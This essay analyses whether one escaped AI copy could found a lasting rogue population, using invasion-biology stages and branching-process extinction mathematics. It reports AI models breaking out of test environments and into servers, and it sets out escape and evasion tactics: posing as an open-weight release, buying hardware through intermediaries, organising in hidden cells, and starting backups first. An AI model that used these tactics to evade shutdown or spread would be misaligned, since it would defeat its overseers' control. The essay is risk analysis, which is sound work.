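# Whether one escaped AI copy is enough to found a lasting rogue population

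## What it means for an escaped AI to establish itself

Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. An escaped system might stop running within hours, carry on as a single copy, or become the ancestor of a population that nobody can remove. There is no track record of what happens to AI systems after they escape, but biologists have recorded the fate of thousands of species that people carried to new places, and they have developed terms for the ways newcomers fail or establish themselves.

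### Stored copies and running copies

A model's weights are the parameters it uses to turn inputs into outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), and they produce nothing until a computer loads them. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, also needs other software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore requires self-replication to produce a complete, working replica, with the weights, application code and runtime environment all in place on the new machine.

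Keeping a model running is a continuing expense, whereas its file only has to be copied once. The essay *Personality self-replicators* estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte. A one-gigabit connection can transfer that much data in a little over two hours, and the file can then sit on a disk for years at almost no cost. But a running copy needs chips and electricity every hour, and usually an account in good standing with whoever owns the chips.

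The amount of hardware a copy needs varies widely with the size of the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Alibaba's Qwen team released a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in August 2026, and Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* notes that few organisations can run a model that large. Small models need much less, and KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported in October 2026 that they may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens.

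A dormant copy is a set of stored weights that runs only if a person or program starts it. Dormant copies don't add to the number of systems at large, but they make a rogue population harder to eliminate, because it could fall to zero running copies and later be restarted from a stored one. Ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model across many chips, and *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

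### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged two older schemes, one popular with botanists and the other with zoologists. The merged framework divides an invasion into four stages, each with barriers a species must cross to reach the next. The intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES has since adopted these stages and barriers in its glossary, under *invasion stages*. The right-hand column below gives the closest equivalent for an AI system.

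| Stage | What a species has to get past | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography: people carry it beyond its native range | The files reach a machine outside the developer's control |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation: it leaves the cage or the garden | A copy starts running there, free of anyone's supervision |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction, over several generations | Running copies start new ones at least as fast as copies stop, with no further escapes |
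| Spread | Distance, then unfamiliar environments | Copies take hold with other hosting companies and on other kinds of hardware |

An escape is an introduction, meaning that it puts a founder (an individual or a running copy from which a population might descend) in a place where nobody is confining it. It does not determine the outcome of the two stages that follow. A stolen file that nobody has started has not yet been introduced, just as a bird still in its travelling cage has not.

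Blackburn and colleagues sort what can happen to newcomers into four categories: they die quickly, survive without reproducing, reproduce without keeping up their numbers, or form a population that sustains itself. Only the last counts as established. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has had several of these outcomes. In Britain, cage birds occasionally escape and soon die. On the island of Tresco, off Cornwall, a small flock lived and bred in the open from 1972 to 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter, so Blackburn and colleagues do not class it as self-sustaining. In Florida, the birds increased and spread widely before declining for unknown reasons.

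Escaped AI copies could end up in each of these positions. One might lose its server after two days, when a stolen payment card stops working. Another might keep its server for a year but never manage to start a second copy. A third might start a dozen others that all live on money from a human sympathiser, so that they depend on human support as the Tresco budgerigars did. The last case is plausible, since *Personality self-replicators* points to a developer who already wants to build self-replicating agents and release them.

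The incidents of 2026 belong early in this sequence. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack as a running example. It distinguishes breaking out of a test environment and breaking into somebody else's computers, both of which have happened, from full escape. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026, though newspapers might reasonably call the July attack an escape.

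The most extreme case is what AI researchers call rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and that no party has the authority to shut down everywhere. This description combines two properties that biologists treat separately, whether a population can sustain itself and whether it can be removed. Establishment makes removal harder, but an established population can still be small or concentrated enough for a determined agency to eradicate it by removing every individual or copy that could restart it.

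In the biological scheme, a spreading species usually meets less familiar conditions the farther it travels, so spread amounts to a series of new establishments. This part of the scheme needs adjusting for software, because physical distance makes little difference to a program. Two data centres run by the same cloud company on different continents may be nearly identical habitats, with the same identity checks and the same abuse team, while a rival company's data centre across the street may be quite different.

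### Three things that could multiply

Discussions of escaped AI often run together three kinds of replicator, which differ in what they copy and in who could switch them off.

Self-exfiltration takes its name from the case of a proprietary model that copies its own weights. A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, revoke their access or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The paper is discussing deliberate releases, but its argument applies equally to weights that left without permission, because the escaped copy would keep running even if the developer retired the model from its own service. The power to stop the copy passes to whoever controls the hardware, which may be a cloud company or a business whose servers the agent has broken into,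 but they have to find the copy first.

An agent could also leave its own weights where they are and install an open-weight model on a machine it has rented or hacked. Security around the developer's weights wouldn't stop this, because nothing secret leaves the developer's premises. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts closed models, which people generally reach through an interface the deployer controls, with open-weight models, which nobody can monitor centrally. Download sites can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misuse, but they add that a motivated actor can still find a copy elsewhere. Again, only the owner of the hardware can dependably shut the model down. Unlike in biological reproduction, the offspring may be a different and weaker model than the parent.

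The smallest replicator copies no model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026, runs agents whose distinctive character is stored in a few text files of instructions and memory, about 50 kilobytes in total. The agents use a commercial language model over the internet for reasoning. *Personality self-replicators* describes a harmless example in which an agent uses its owner's credentials to rent a virtual server, downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies its own files across and starts the new instance. The transfer takes about a second.

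Such an agent is easy to copy but depends on many parties. The hosting company can close the server, the model provider can refuse the calls on which every decision depends, and payment companies can cut off the money. According to the essay, none of these measures is guaranteed to work, since an agent can change hosts, move to another provider or pay in cryptocurrency, and stopping it could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The model provider's ability to refuse calls deserves the most attention because it can stop many copies at once, wherever they are, which nobody can do to a model running from its own stored weights. But it works only while the agents need that provider, and an agent that learns to run on an open-weight model no longer does.

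### Counting a population

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) measures a population by counting the active AI systems that can contribute to later attempts to add more. Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a machine does not increase the count until another such system is active. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one member if they act as one system, so an escaped agent working with a hundred subagents in this way is still one founder. A new member need not be an exact copy, since an agent might recruit an AI system that was already running. This definition works for all three kinds of replicator and excludes a copy that runs but could never help to start another.

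Whether an escaped AI establishes itself depends mainly on two quantities. The loss rate is the share of running copies that stop in a given time because the money runs out, the hardware fails or somebody shuts them down. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new running copies that one copy produces before it is lost. If R stays below one, each generation is smaller on average than the one before and the population dies out, while if R stays above one, the population tends to grow.

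Suppose that 20 per cent of escaped copies stop each week, so that a copy lasts five weeks on average. If a copy starts a new one every ten weeks, it starts an average of 0.5 new copies before it stops, so R is 0.5. A population of ten copies would eventually die out. If hosting companies then become less vigilant and the loss rate drops to 5 per cent, the average copy lasts twenty weeks and starts two new ones. R is now 2, although the software is no better at copying itself. R therefore depends on the AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself, so testing the system alone cannot measure it.

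R also doesn't measure how fast a population grows. With a loss rate of 20 per cent a week and one new copy every four weeks, R is 1.25 and the population doubles in about fourteen weeks. If those weeks were hours, R would still be 1.25, but the population would double in about fourteen hours, leaving a defender far less time to notice. And because R is an average, it is a poor guide to what happens to a single copy. Even where R is 1.25, a lone founder can lose its server on the first day, before it has started another copy. Crawley and Tanaka add that R may itself depend on how many copies there are to work together.

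### Three readings of "one escape is enough"

The alignment researcher Jan Leike has argued that an escape would be irreversible, and people often shorten worries like this to "one escape is enough." The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

In its weakest form, the claim that one escape is enough means only that a lasting population could descend from a single running copy. A single well-documented case would prove this, and it would be false if small groups of copies always declined, for instance because a lone copy could not do something that a group can.

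A stronger reading of the claim is that one escape is *probably* enough, so a developer who learns of an escape should expect a lasting population to follow. For this to be true, a single founder's line must have a better than even chance of surviving its first few losses under the defences that actually exist. Showing that R can exceed one does not establish this. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The spread of non-native species* that many species reach new places without establishing there, which is at least a reason not to treat arrival as success.

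Even if each escape is likely to fail, one of many may eventually succeed. If every escape has a 5 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, and the escapes are independent, then fifty of them give a 92 per cent chance that at least one does. Biologists call the number of founders that arrive "propagule pressure", which includes both the size of each introduction and the number of introductions.

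The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that escapes are independent. Defenders may learn from each failed escape and make the next one harder, or developers may release more capable models and make it easier. The true figure may also be zero. Blackburn and colleagues stress that one failure does not rule out later success with the same species in the same place, and cite the starlings of New York. They also describe an insect, *Sibinia fastigiata*, that Australian authorities released repeatedly to control an invasive shrub. It never established itself, perhaps because the shrub flowered at different times there than in the insect's native range. If that is the reason, more releases would not have helped.

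## The argument that one escape is enough

The claim that an escape is probably impossible to reverse goes back at least to September 2023, when Leike made it in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike's rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it is running on their own servers. If it is running on someone else's, they can contact the operator, who may not answer or cooperate. The model, or anyone else who gets hold of it, can easily make copies and backups, and finding them all is very hard.

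Leike's reasoning makes it likely that somebody will still have the weights years later, since they are as hard to recall as a leaked film. As it stands, it doesn't show that any copy will still be running, because a rogue copy would also have to pay for its own servers.

Leike also distinguished between being able to escape and trying to. A model that could escape might have no inclination to, while another might escape only because a person told it to. Better security would make escapes rarer, but the models that still escaped would be more capable and so could do more harm. They would presumably also be better at surviving, so a developer with excellent security should expect few founders but worry more about each.

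### The argument step by step

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model for rogue replication in November 2024. As *The Closing Window* summarises it, a rogue system would acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to obstacles such as attempts to shut it down. AI researchers call this combination autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Together with Leike's point about hidden copies, it gives an argument with four premises:

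1. A model can get a complete, working copy of itself running on hardware that its developer does not control.
2. That copy can earn, steal or receive enough computing power to keep running.
3. Before it stops, it can start other copies, which do the same, until there are many.
4. Once there are many copies, defenders cannot find and stop them all.

If all four premises are true, one escape is enough to found a lasting population. The claim about a single escape depends mainly on the third premise, because a copy could satisfy the first two by running for a year and still leave no descendants, and the fourth matters only once a population exists.

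The third premise also tends to get the least argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports the first two with tests showing that GPT-4 and Claude could find computing resources online, set up basic servers and persuade people to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. The paper then takes multiplication for granted by describing what a "successfully replicating system" could do.

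The same paper estimates that autonomous replication would require a model to handle tasks that take weeks. In 2025, GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two hours and seventeen minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for this task length. After sixteen months at that pace, it would reach about 36 hours, most of a working week, by December 2026. That would be approaching the threshold but still below it.

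The argument is easier to defend if people help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from AI systems that replicate on their own initiative, and notes that the second threat faces additional barriers. Someone who releases an agent can give it a server and money, which satisfies the first two premises. They can also release another if the first fails, so they don't need any single founder to succeed.

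Size is an obstacle for the most capable models. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty of Nvidia's B300 chips to run. Few data centres could host it, and a stolen copy would tie up hardware worth millions of dollars, so somebody would notice. Goedecke suggests that the model could get round this by passing itself off as an open-weight release, so that other people willingly pay to run it. One leak could then produce thousands of running copies without the AI starting any of them. Their operators would control most of them, but each would be another chance for a copy to escape. This may be the best defence of the third premise, and it depends on one escape leading to many more.

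### What the scenarios assume

Several writers have imagined in detail how the first escapes might go. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly powerful models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The figures in the alternative version are assumptions, although its author gives supporting forecasts.

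In the timeline, the first model that can replicate without human control appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, when a capable enough open-weight model comes out. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose with instructions to copy itself and some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. Of these, 70 per cent are devoted to earning money, and most of those pay some of it to the people who released them. By the following spring, about a million copies are running.

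This population has many founders, which makes its growth much easier to believe. To reach 100,000 copies in five months, a single founder would need almost seventeen doublings, or one every nine days, while a thousand founders would need fewer than seven, or one about every three weeks. Even if every number in the timeline is right, it is therefore weak evidence about whether one escape is enough.

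The rogue AIs also don't depend on stealth. Governments know about them within months but cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. One cloud provider notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for very large workloads and realises that they may belong to a powerful AI. The provider would probably lose the hardware without compensation if it reported this, so it, or a rogue employee, copies the weights and sells access to them. The scenario is fictional, but it shows a gap in Goedecke's objection, because the person who notices a stolen model may have reasons not to stop it.

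Events have so far lagged behind the timeline. In February 2026, about when the timeline expects the first rogue-capable model, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Capable open-weight models came out later that year, but no known wave of rogue copies followed. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. On 31 October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI was coming soon. By then, the timeline has close to 100,000 copies at large. A small population could conceivably stay hidden, but that many copies, many of them committing crimes, would be hard to miss.

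The 2026 incidents bear mostly on whether a model can get out at all. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. Sceptics in the same article, including the computer scientist Vishal Misra, reply that the agents were doing what people had trained them to do and that the test environments were badly secured. That is a fair objection to calling the agents rebellious, but it is less reassuring about containment, since an agent can escape while pursuing its assigned task.

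It also matters whether the weights left the server or only the agent's actions reached the outside world. Participants in a forum thread, *but have the weights left the server*, discussed this after the July attack because the model seemed to have gained full control of the machine it was running on. At least one participant thought it unlikely that the weights had left, in which case the model carried out a serious break-in without being copied elsewhere.

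It is too early to check a more recent forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

The timeline's author also planned a story in which the much stronger Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, and compared four earlier stories to prepare for it. In two of them the escape goes largely undetected, and in a third the developer announces it. In the fourth, several weak AIs leak onto the internet, everybody knows about them, and they affect the world less than the AIs in the other three. The author leaned towards having Agent-4 lie low, because an obvious threat might provoke a worldwide shutdown of AI chips.

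In the stories that start from one escape, the AI that escapes has extraordinary abilities. One takes control of a billion devices through a bug in Linux, and another designs new pathogens. In the stories where the rogue AIs are closer to human ability or below it, many of them get loose. None of the stories follows one unremarkable model after a single escape.

### The 2024 debate

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that AI safety researchers were paying too little attention to ARA. The main argument was that an AI can support itself if it steadily earns enough to rent the chip it runs on, for example a dollar an hour. Segerie expected something like exponential growth to follow, though growth would require a surplus, since a copy that earns exactly its rent survives without multiplying. Segerie expected the number of copies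 to level off eventually, but by then the AI might be like an endemic virus, always present somewhere and very hard to get rid of.

Segerie thought that even restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough. People could download the model and launch it again, or an agent could lie dormant on somebody's own computer, and it would need to survive in only one place to spread again. This is the closest anyone in the exchange came to defending the third premise directly, but the argument is circular. The last copy left after a purge is in much the same position as the first copy after an escape, so if a lone copy usually fails, the survivor usually will too. Unlike a single escape, though, a purge might leave hundreds of dormant copies, each of which could be started at a different time.

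One sceptic replied that ARA was not a compelling threat. Rogue AIs would operate on the fringes of society, constantly resisting detection and shutdown. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police as well. The sceptic conceded that a superintelligence could do all this, but thought a system of roughly human ability probably could not. The sceptic saw a more urgent worry in the millions of other AI systems that people would deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work.

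The sceptic also thought that a larger operation would be easier to detect, and that it is relatively easy to stop criminals spending money on computing power, even though it is hard to stop them getting the money. Another participant replied more narrowly that rogue AIs of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. They could buy gaming chips in shops through hired intermediaries, set up fake start-ups to order more, and place the machines with hosting companies that ask few questions. The week before, somebody else in the discussion had rented three servers, each with eight high-end chips, without any identity check. The rogue AIs could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Insurgent groups and criminal hacker networks have survived this way against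 well-funded opponents.

The argument about cells is persuasive for a population that already has dozens of members, but it doesn't apply to a lone copy. A lone copy has one server and one payment method, and no other copies that would survive its mistakes. It would have to get through its most fragile period before cells could protect it.

Another objection came from a commenter who expected companies to deploy their own self-copying agents under legal supervision. These agents would compete for the same paid work and the same chips, lowering what an AI can earn and raising what it costs to run until the two were about equal. A rogue copy would then have no surplus to spend on making more copies. This objection is fairly strong for copies that earn money through honest work, but much weaker for those that steal computing power or make money from fraud.

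### Persistence and catastrophe

Much of the 2024 disagreement came from treating two questions as one. The sceptic mainly asked whether rogue AIs could become powerful, while the person who replied argued that they would be hard to shut down. The latter explicitly declined to claim that rogue AIs could obtain even 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, or that surviving would make them capable of a takeover.

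Leike had made a similar distinction. He thought an escaped model would most likely be unable to build better models, so its abilities would fall behind. It might earn enough to cover its cloud bills in some niche, possibly a criminal one. This could cause a great deal of chaos without necessarily being a catastrophe. *The Closing Window* also allows that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm.

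To get from a surviving population to a disaster, the argument needs a fifth premise, that the population becomes more dangerous over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that this would happen through natural selection, as copies that evade detection better or make money more efficiently replace the others. But selection requires copies to differ in ways they pass on, and exact copies of a file do not differ. The variation would have to come from further training or from changes to a copy's instructions and surrounding software. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs can improve themselves only in these ways, and they remain well behind the leading companies.

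A rogue population could improve more quickly by switching to better models. When the weights of Agent-2 leak in that scenario, copies of this better model soon replace most of the existing rogue population. A real population could make the same switch whenever a stronger open-weight model came out, without doing any research of its own. Leike's expectation that an escaped model would become outdated is therefore more likely to hold for one set of weights than for a population that can switch to newer ones. The population would still be weaker than the best private models, but survivors that were harmless one year might not be harmless three years later.

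Harm does not require persistence either. The July attack on Hugging Face did damage without founding a rogue population. A sufficiently capable system might do something terrible in a week and then disappear, even if it had little chance of founding a lasting population.

Even a weak population could matter if governments decided to slow AI development, because rogue AIs would not comply. The sceptic in the 2024 debate expected that a world able to coordinate on a major slowdown could also severely restrict rogue agents. Another participant replied that this would reduce but not remove the risk, and guessed that powerful AIs at large might still make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. The sceptic's argument seems right for large data centres, which a slowdown would already require monitoring closely. It is less convincing for small models on ordinary hardware, which a slowdown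 could reasonably leave alone.

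## The odds that a single founder's line survives

A lone founder's line can die out even when R is above one. Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked on the mathematics for calculating the odds in the 1870s to explain why aristocratic surnames were dying out, and epidemiologists now use it for the first few cases of a disease. Nobody has a reliable figure for the R of an escaped AI, but the same mathematics can be used to calculate how large R would have to be before one founder would probably be enough.

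### From two rates to a probability

Suppose every running copy starts new copies at a rate b and stops at a rate d, whatever its age and however many others are running. Mathematicians call this a birth-death process. Let q be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out, and consider the first thing that happens to the founder. With probability d/(b + d) it stops, and the line is over. With probability b/(b + d) it starts a second copy before it stops. There are then two copies, each in the position the founder was in, and both lines must die out for the population to disappear, which has probability q × q. Adding the two possibilities gives:

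q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If copies stop at least as fast as they start new ones, extinction is certain. If b is greater than d, the line dies out with probability d/b. Since R is b/d, one founder's line survives with probability 1 − 1/R. With n founders, the population dies out only if all n lines do, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1/R)ⁿ. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) uses the same formulas for the first cases of an epidemic.

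A single founder's line has a 9 per cent chance of surviving at R = 1.1, 20 per cent at R = 1.25 and 50 per cent at R = 2. With ten founders at R = 1.1, the chance that at least one line survives is 61 per cent. One escape can therefore be enough when R is just above one, which is the weakest reading of the claim, but it is probably enough only when R is above 2.

At R = 1, where each copy replaces itself once on average, the average population stays constant, but every line eventually dies out, even if some last a long time. This strengthens the objection from the 2024 debate that competition would leave rogue copies with no surplus, because a line would still die out if its copies earned only enough to pay their rent and occasionally replace themselves.

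An average can also obscure how often founders fail. Crawley and Tanaka begin with a model in which AI systems don't cooperate. The population grows if the chance that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the number of systems a success adds, exceeds the share lost in the meantime. Population size cancels out, so a population of one grows at the same percentage rate as a population of a thousand. That is correct for the average over many escapes, but if a hundred copies escaped separately with an R of 1.1, about 91 of the lines would die out and the other nine would account for all the growth.

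### Two populations with the same R

Suppose every copy of an AI starts exactly two others before it stops. R, the average number of new copies each copy starts, is 2, and the line can never die out. Now suppose that nine copies in ten start none, while the tenth gets into a company's cloud account and starts twenty. R is still 2, but a single founder's line now survives only about 8 per cent of the time, mostly because the founder has a 90 per cent chance of starting no copies.

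The Galton-Watson equation covers all such cases. If p₀ is the chance that a copy starts no others, p₁ the chance that it starts one, and so on, then:

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

Each term is the chance of having a given number of offspring, multiplied by the chance that all their lines fail. The extinction probability is the equation's smallest non-negative solution, as Alexander and Day (2010) explain for disease outbreaks in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*.

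If all copies last equally long and start others at random at a steady rate, the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution. The equation becomes q = e^(−R(1−q)), and at R = 2 the line survives about 80 per cent of the time. In the birth-death process it survives only 50 per cent of the time, because lifespans vary and a third of copies stop before starting any others, compared with 14 per cent in the Poisson case.

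When a few individuals produce most of the offspring, epidemiologists use the negative binomial distribution, which has two parameters. R is the mean number of offspring, and k is smaller when the offspring are spread less evenly. The probability q that the line dies out then satisfies q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k), which gives the same answer as the birth-death process when k = 1. With k = 0.1 and R = 3, 71 per cent of copies start no others, and a lone founder's line survives about 16 per cent of the time.

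| R | Poisson offspring | Birth-death process (k = 1) | Very uneven offspring (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 16% |

In the right-hand column, raising R improves the odds of survival only a little. When k = 0.1, R would have to be about 205 to give a lone founder's line an even chance of surviving, compared with 1.4 in the Poisson case.

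Some real diseases spread almost this unevenly. Hartfield and Alizon use a k of 0.16 for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. For COVID-19, *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* cites analyses in which as few as 2 to 10 per cent of infected people may have caused up to 80 per cent of infections.

Copies of one file have the same abilities, but what each can do also depends on where it is. One copy may land on a home computer and find nothing it can use, while another may find a password for a cloud account with a high spending limit. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a success can give a copy the access it needs to set up many systems in parallel. Such access tends to come all at once or not at all.

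How uneven the results would be probably depends on how the copies get their hardware. An agent that rents one server at a time with its earnings would have fairly even results, closer to the left-hand side of the table. An agent that steals its hardware would be closer to the right. Whoever writes the agent's instructions could also make the results more even by having every new copy start a backup before doing anything else, which would make a copy less likely to leave no descendants.

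But uneven spread also has a drawback for defenders, because the lines that survive tend to grow faster. They usually owe their survival to one very productive member. Hartfield and Alizon estimate that the SARS outbreak in Singapore would have been very unlikely to die out by chance once about 27 people were infected, three times as many as for a 1966 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham with nearly the same R. That higher threshold should in theory have made SARS easier to contain, but the first reported patient in Singapore infected at least 21 others, bringing the outbreak most of the way to 27.

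### Most failures come early

In the birth-death process, every additional copy multiplies the risk of dying out by 1/R. At R = 1.25, the risk is 80 per cent for a line with one copy, 33 per cent for a line with five and 11 per cent for a line with ten. Hartfield and Alizon use this relationship to calculate that a population needs at least −log(c)/log(R) members to push the risk below some level c. For a risk of 1 per cent, it needs 7 copies at R = 2, 21 at R = 1.25 and 49 at R = 1.1.

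Lines that fail usually do so while they are tiny. At R = 2, a third of founders never copy themselves. Since half of all lines die out, these founders account for two thirds of the failures. The average failed line contains two copies over its whole history, including the founder.

Outbreaks that start with one infected person also often die out. *Reconstruction of the transmission dynamics of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* simulated outbreaks in Thailand that each began with the arrival of one infected person. In 64 per cent of the simulations, the outbreak ended within thirty days. These outbreaks lasted 9.6 days on average, and in about 78 per cent of them the first person infected nobody.

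If escaped copies last five weeks on average and each starts a new one every four weeks on average, R is 1.25. After ten weeks, 61 per cent of single-founder lines have died out, and another 19 per cent of the original lines will die out later. The lines still running at ten weeks have about four copies on average. A line's chance of lasting is one in five at the start, but slightly more than one in two if it survives the first ten weeks.

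Surviving lines give a misleading picture of how well copies do. Averaged over every escape, including the failures, there would be only 1.6 copies per founder after ten weeks. Someone who saw only the surviving lines would count four per founder, and might conclude that the AI was much better at copying itself than it was.

Birmingham had two laboratory escapes of smallpox, in 1966 and 1978. In 1966, doctors did not recognise the disease until around the 45th case, well past the point, at about nine cases, where Hartfield and Alizon estimate that chance extinction becomes very unlikely. In 1978, the authorities quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected, and the disease spread no further. Because people stopped the second outbreak at two cases, it doesn't show that smallpox was bad at spreading.

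### What the formula takes for granted

The formula 1 − 1/R assumes constant rates, so a copy is as likely to stop on its first day as on its hundredth. A newly escaped founder probably faces higher risks than its descendants will, because it has one payment method and no experience of its surroundings. If so, an R based on settled copies overstates the founder's chances. The formula understates them if copies learn to avoid detection or switch to better models, since a line that barely survived its first month could then have a much higher R in its sixth. Crawley and Tanaka also use a constant loss rate, but point out that larger populations might be easier to detect. This would reduce the chance that a line lasts, though it matters little while there are only two or three copies.

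The estimate also assumes that there are always more machines to move to, which makes the odds of survival look too high. Hartfield and Alizon calculate the effect of a limited number of hosts for a disease that people can catch only once. In a population of 10,000, R has to exceed 1.06 for an outbreak to reach the size at which it is likely to take off, and in a population of 100 it has to exceed 1.34. A shortage of hosts would hardly affect the first few weeks for a small model that runs on ordinary computers, but it could decide whether the line survives if only a hundred organisations have the hardware to run the model.

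A shortage of hosts can also end a population that started well. Hartfield and Alizon contrast the 5 to 20 infected people who are typically enough to set off an epidemic with the hundreds of thousands of susceptible people needed to sustain one. An epidemic uses up its hosts as people become immune. Vulnerable machines run out in the same way if their owners fix the flaw that let the agent in, but rented servers do not, because a hosting company can keep renting to anyone who gives a plausible name. A rogue population that depended on one security flaw could therefore grow quickly and still die out.

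The assumption that copies succeed or fail independently is the most doubtful. If copies help one another, a lone founder does worse than an R measured in a group would suggest. Copies also share dangers. The National Academies' *Establishment*, a chapter on how immigrant plants, insects and pathogens take hold, distinguishes bad luck that strikes individuals from bad conditions that affect all of them. If each individual has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to reproduce, a group of ten has an 11 per cent chance of losing every member in a year, and a group of fifty has less than a 0.002 per cent chance. Larger groups are much safer from individual bad luck, but size protects them much less against a drought or a flood.

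A single event could stop every escaped copy at once, such as a software update that closes the flaw they all rely on or a model provider blocking them all. Suppose such an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening each month and no stored copy would survive it. The chance of the line surviving two years is then at most about 29 per cent, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. Copies spread across different companies and kinds of hardware would be safer, because a single event would be less likely to reach them all.

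A field experiment in New Zealand suggests how much shared conditions can make results differ from the formula. Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released psyllids, small insects that feed on a weed, at 55 places along a 135-kilometre line. They planned ten releases each of two, four, ten, thirty and ninety insects, and five of 270. Two of the ten two-insect releases were still there after five years. If each insect had the same independent chance of founding a lasting population, that result would imply success rates of about 67 per cent for releases of ten and over 99 per cent for releases of ninety. The actual rates were 40 and 80 per cent. These are small samples, but the insects in each release shared the same weather and plants, so a release of ninety provided fewer than ninety independent chances.

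### Repeated escapes

If each escape has a probability p of founding a lasting population, and escapes are independent, the chance that at least one of m escapes succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The earlier figure of 92 per cent for fifty escapes comes from setting p at 5 per cent, which corresponds to an R of only 1.05 in the birth-death process.

Jerde and Lewis (2007), in *Waiting for Invasions*, use this formula to work out how long a species that keeps arriving takes to establish itself. The average wait is 1/p, so if each escape has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the first success comes on average at the twentieth escape. The wait varies widely, with a standard deviation of 19.5 escapes, and there is an even chance of a success by the fourteenth. Jerde and Lewis point out that making each arrival less likely to succeed delays the first success but also makes its date harder to predict,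 which is awkward for anyone trying to prevent invasions. A long run of failed escapes would be weak evidence that the next one will fail, because even with a 5 per cent chance of success each time, ten escapes in a row have a 60 per cent chance of all failing.

Fifty founders escaping together would have the same odds as fifty escaping one at a time if their fates were strictly independent, but in practice the odds differ. In simulations that the National Academies describe, a single large introduction worked best for insects that do poorly in small numbers if conditions were steady, while many small introductions worked better if conditions varied a lot. *Parsing propagule pressure* also simulated both strategies and found that the better one depended on when success was measured. More numerous, smaller introductions were more likely to have founded a population seven generations after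 the first arrival, but fewer, larger ones were more likely to have done so three generations after the last.

Those results don't show what happens if every attempt faces the same obstacle. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, looked at dung beetles that Australian scientists released to clear cattle dung from pastures. One species established itself in 223 of 293 places. The number of beetles released, which ranged from 53 to 7,380, made little difference. Temperature in the wettest part of the year mattered far more. All 37 releases failed where it averaged below 15 degrees, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25 degrees, so the average success rate of 76 per cent would be useless for predicting either group. For a second species, conditions varied much less from place to place, the number released mattered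 a great deal, and the independence formula fitted about as well as a more complicated one.

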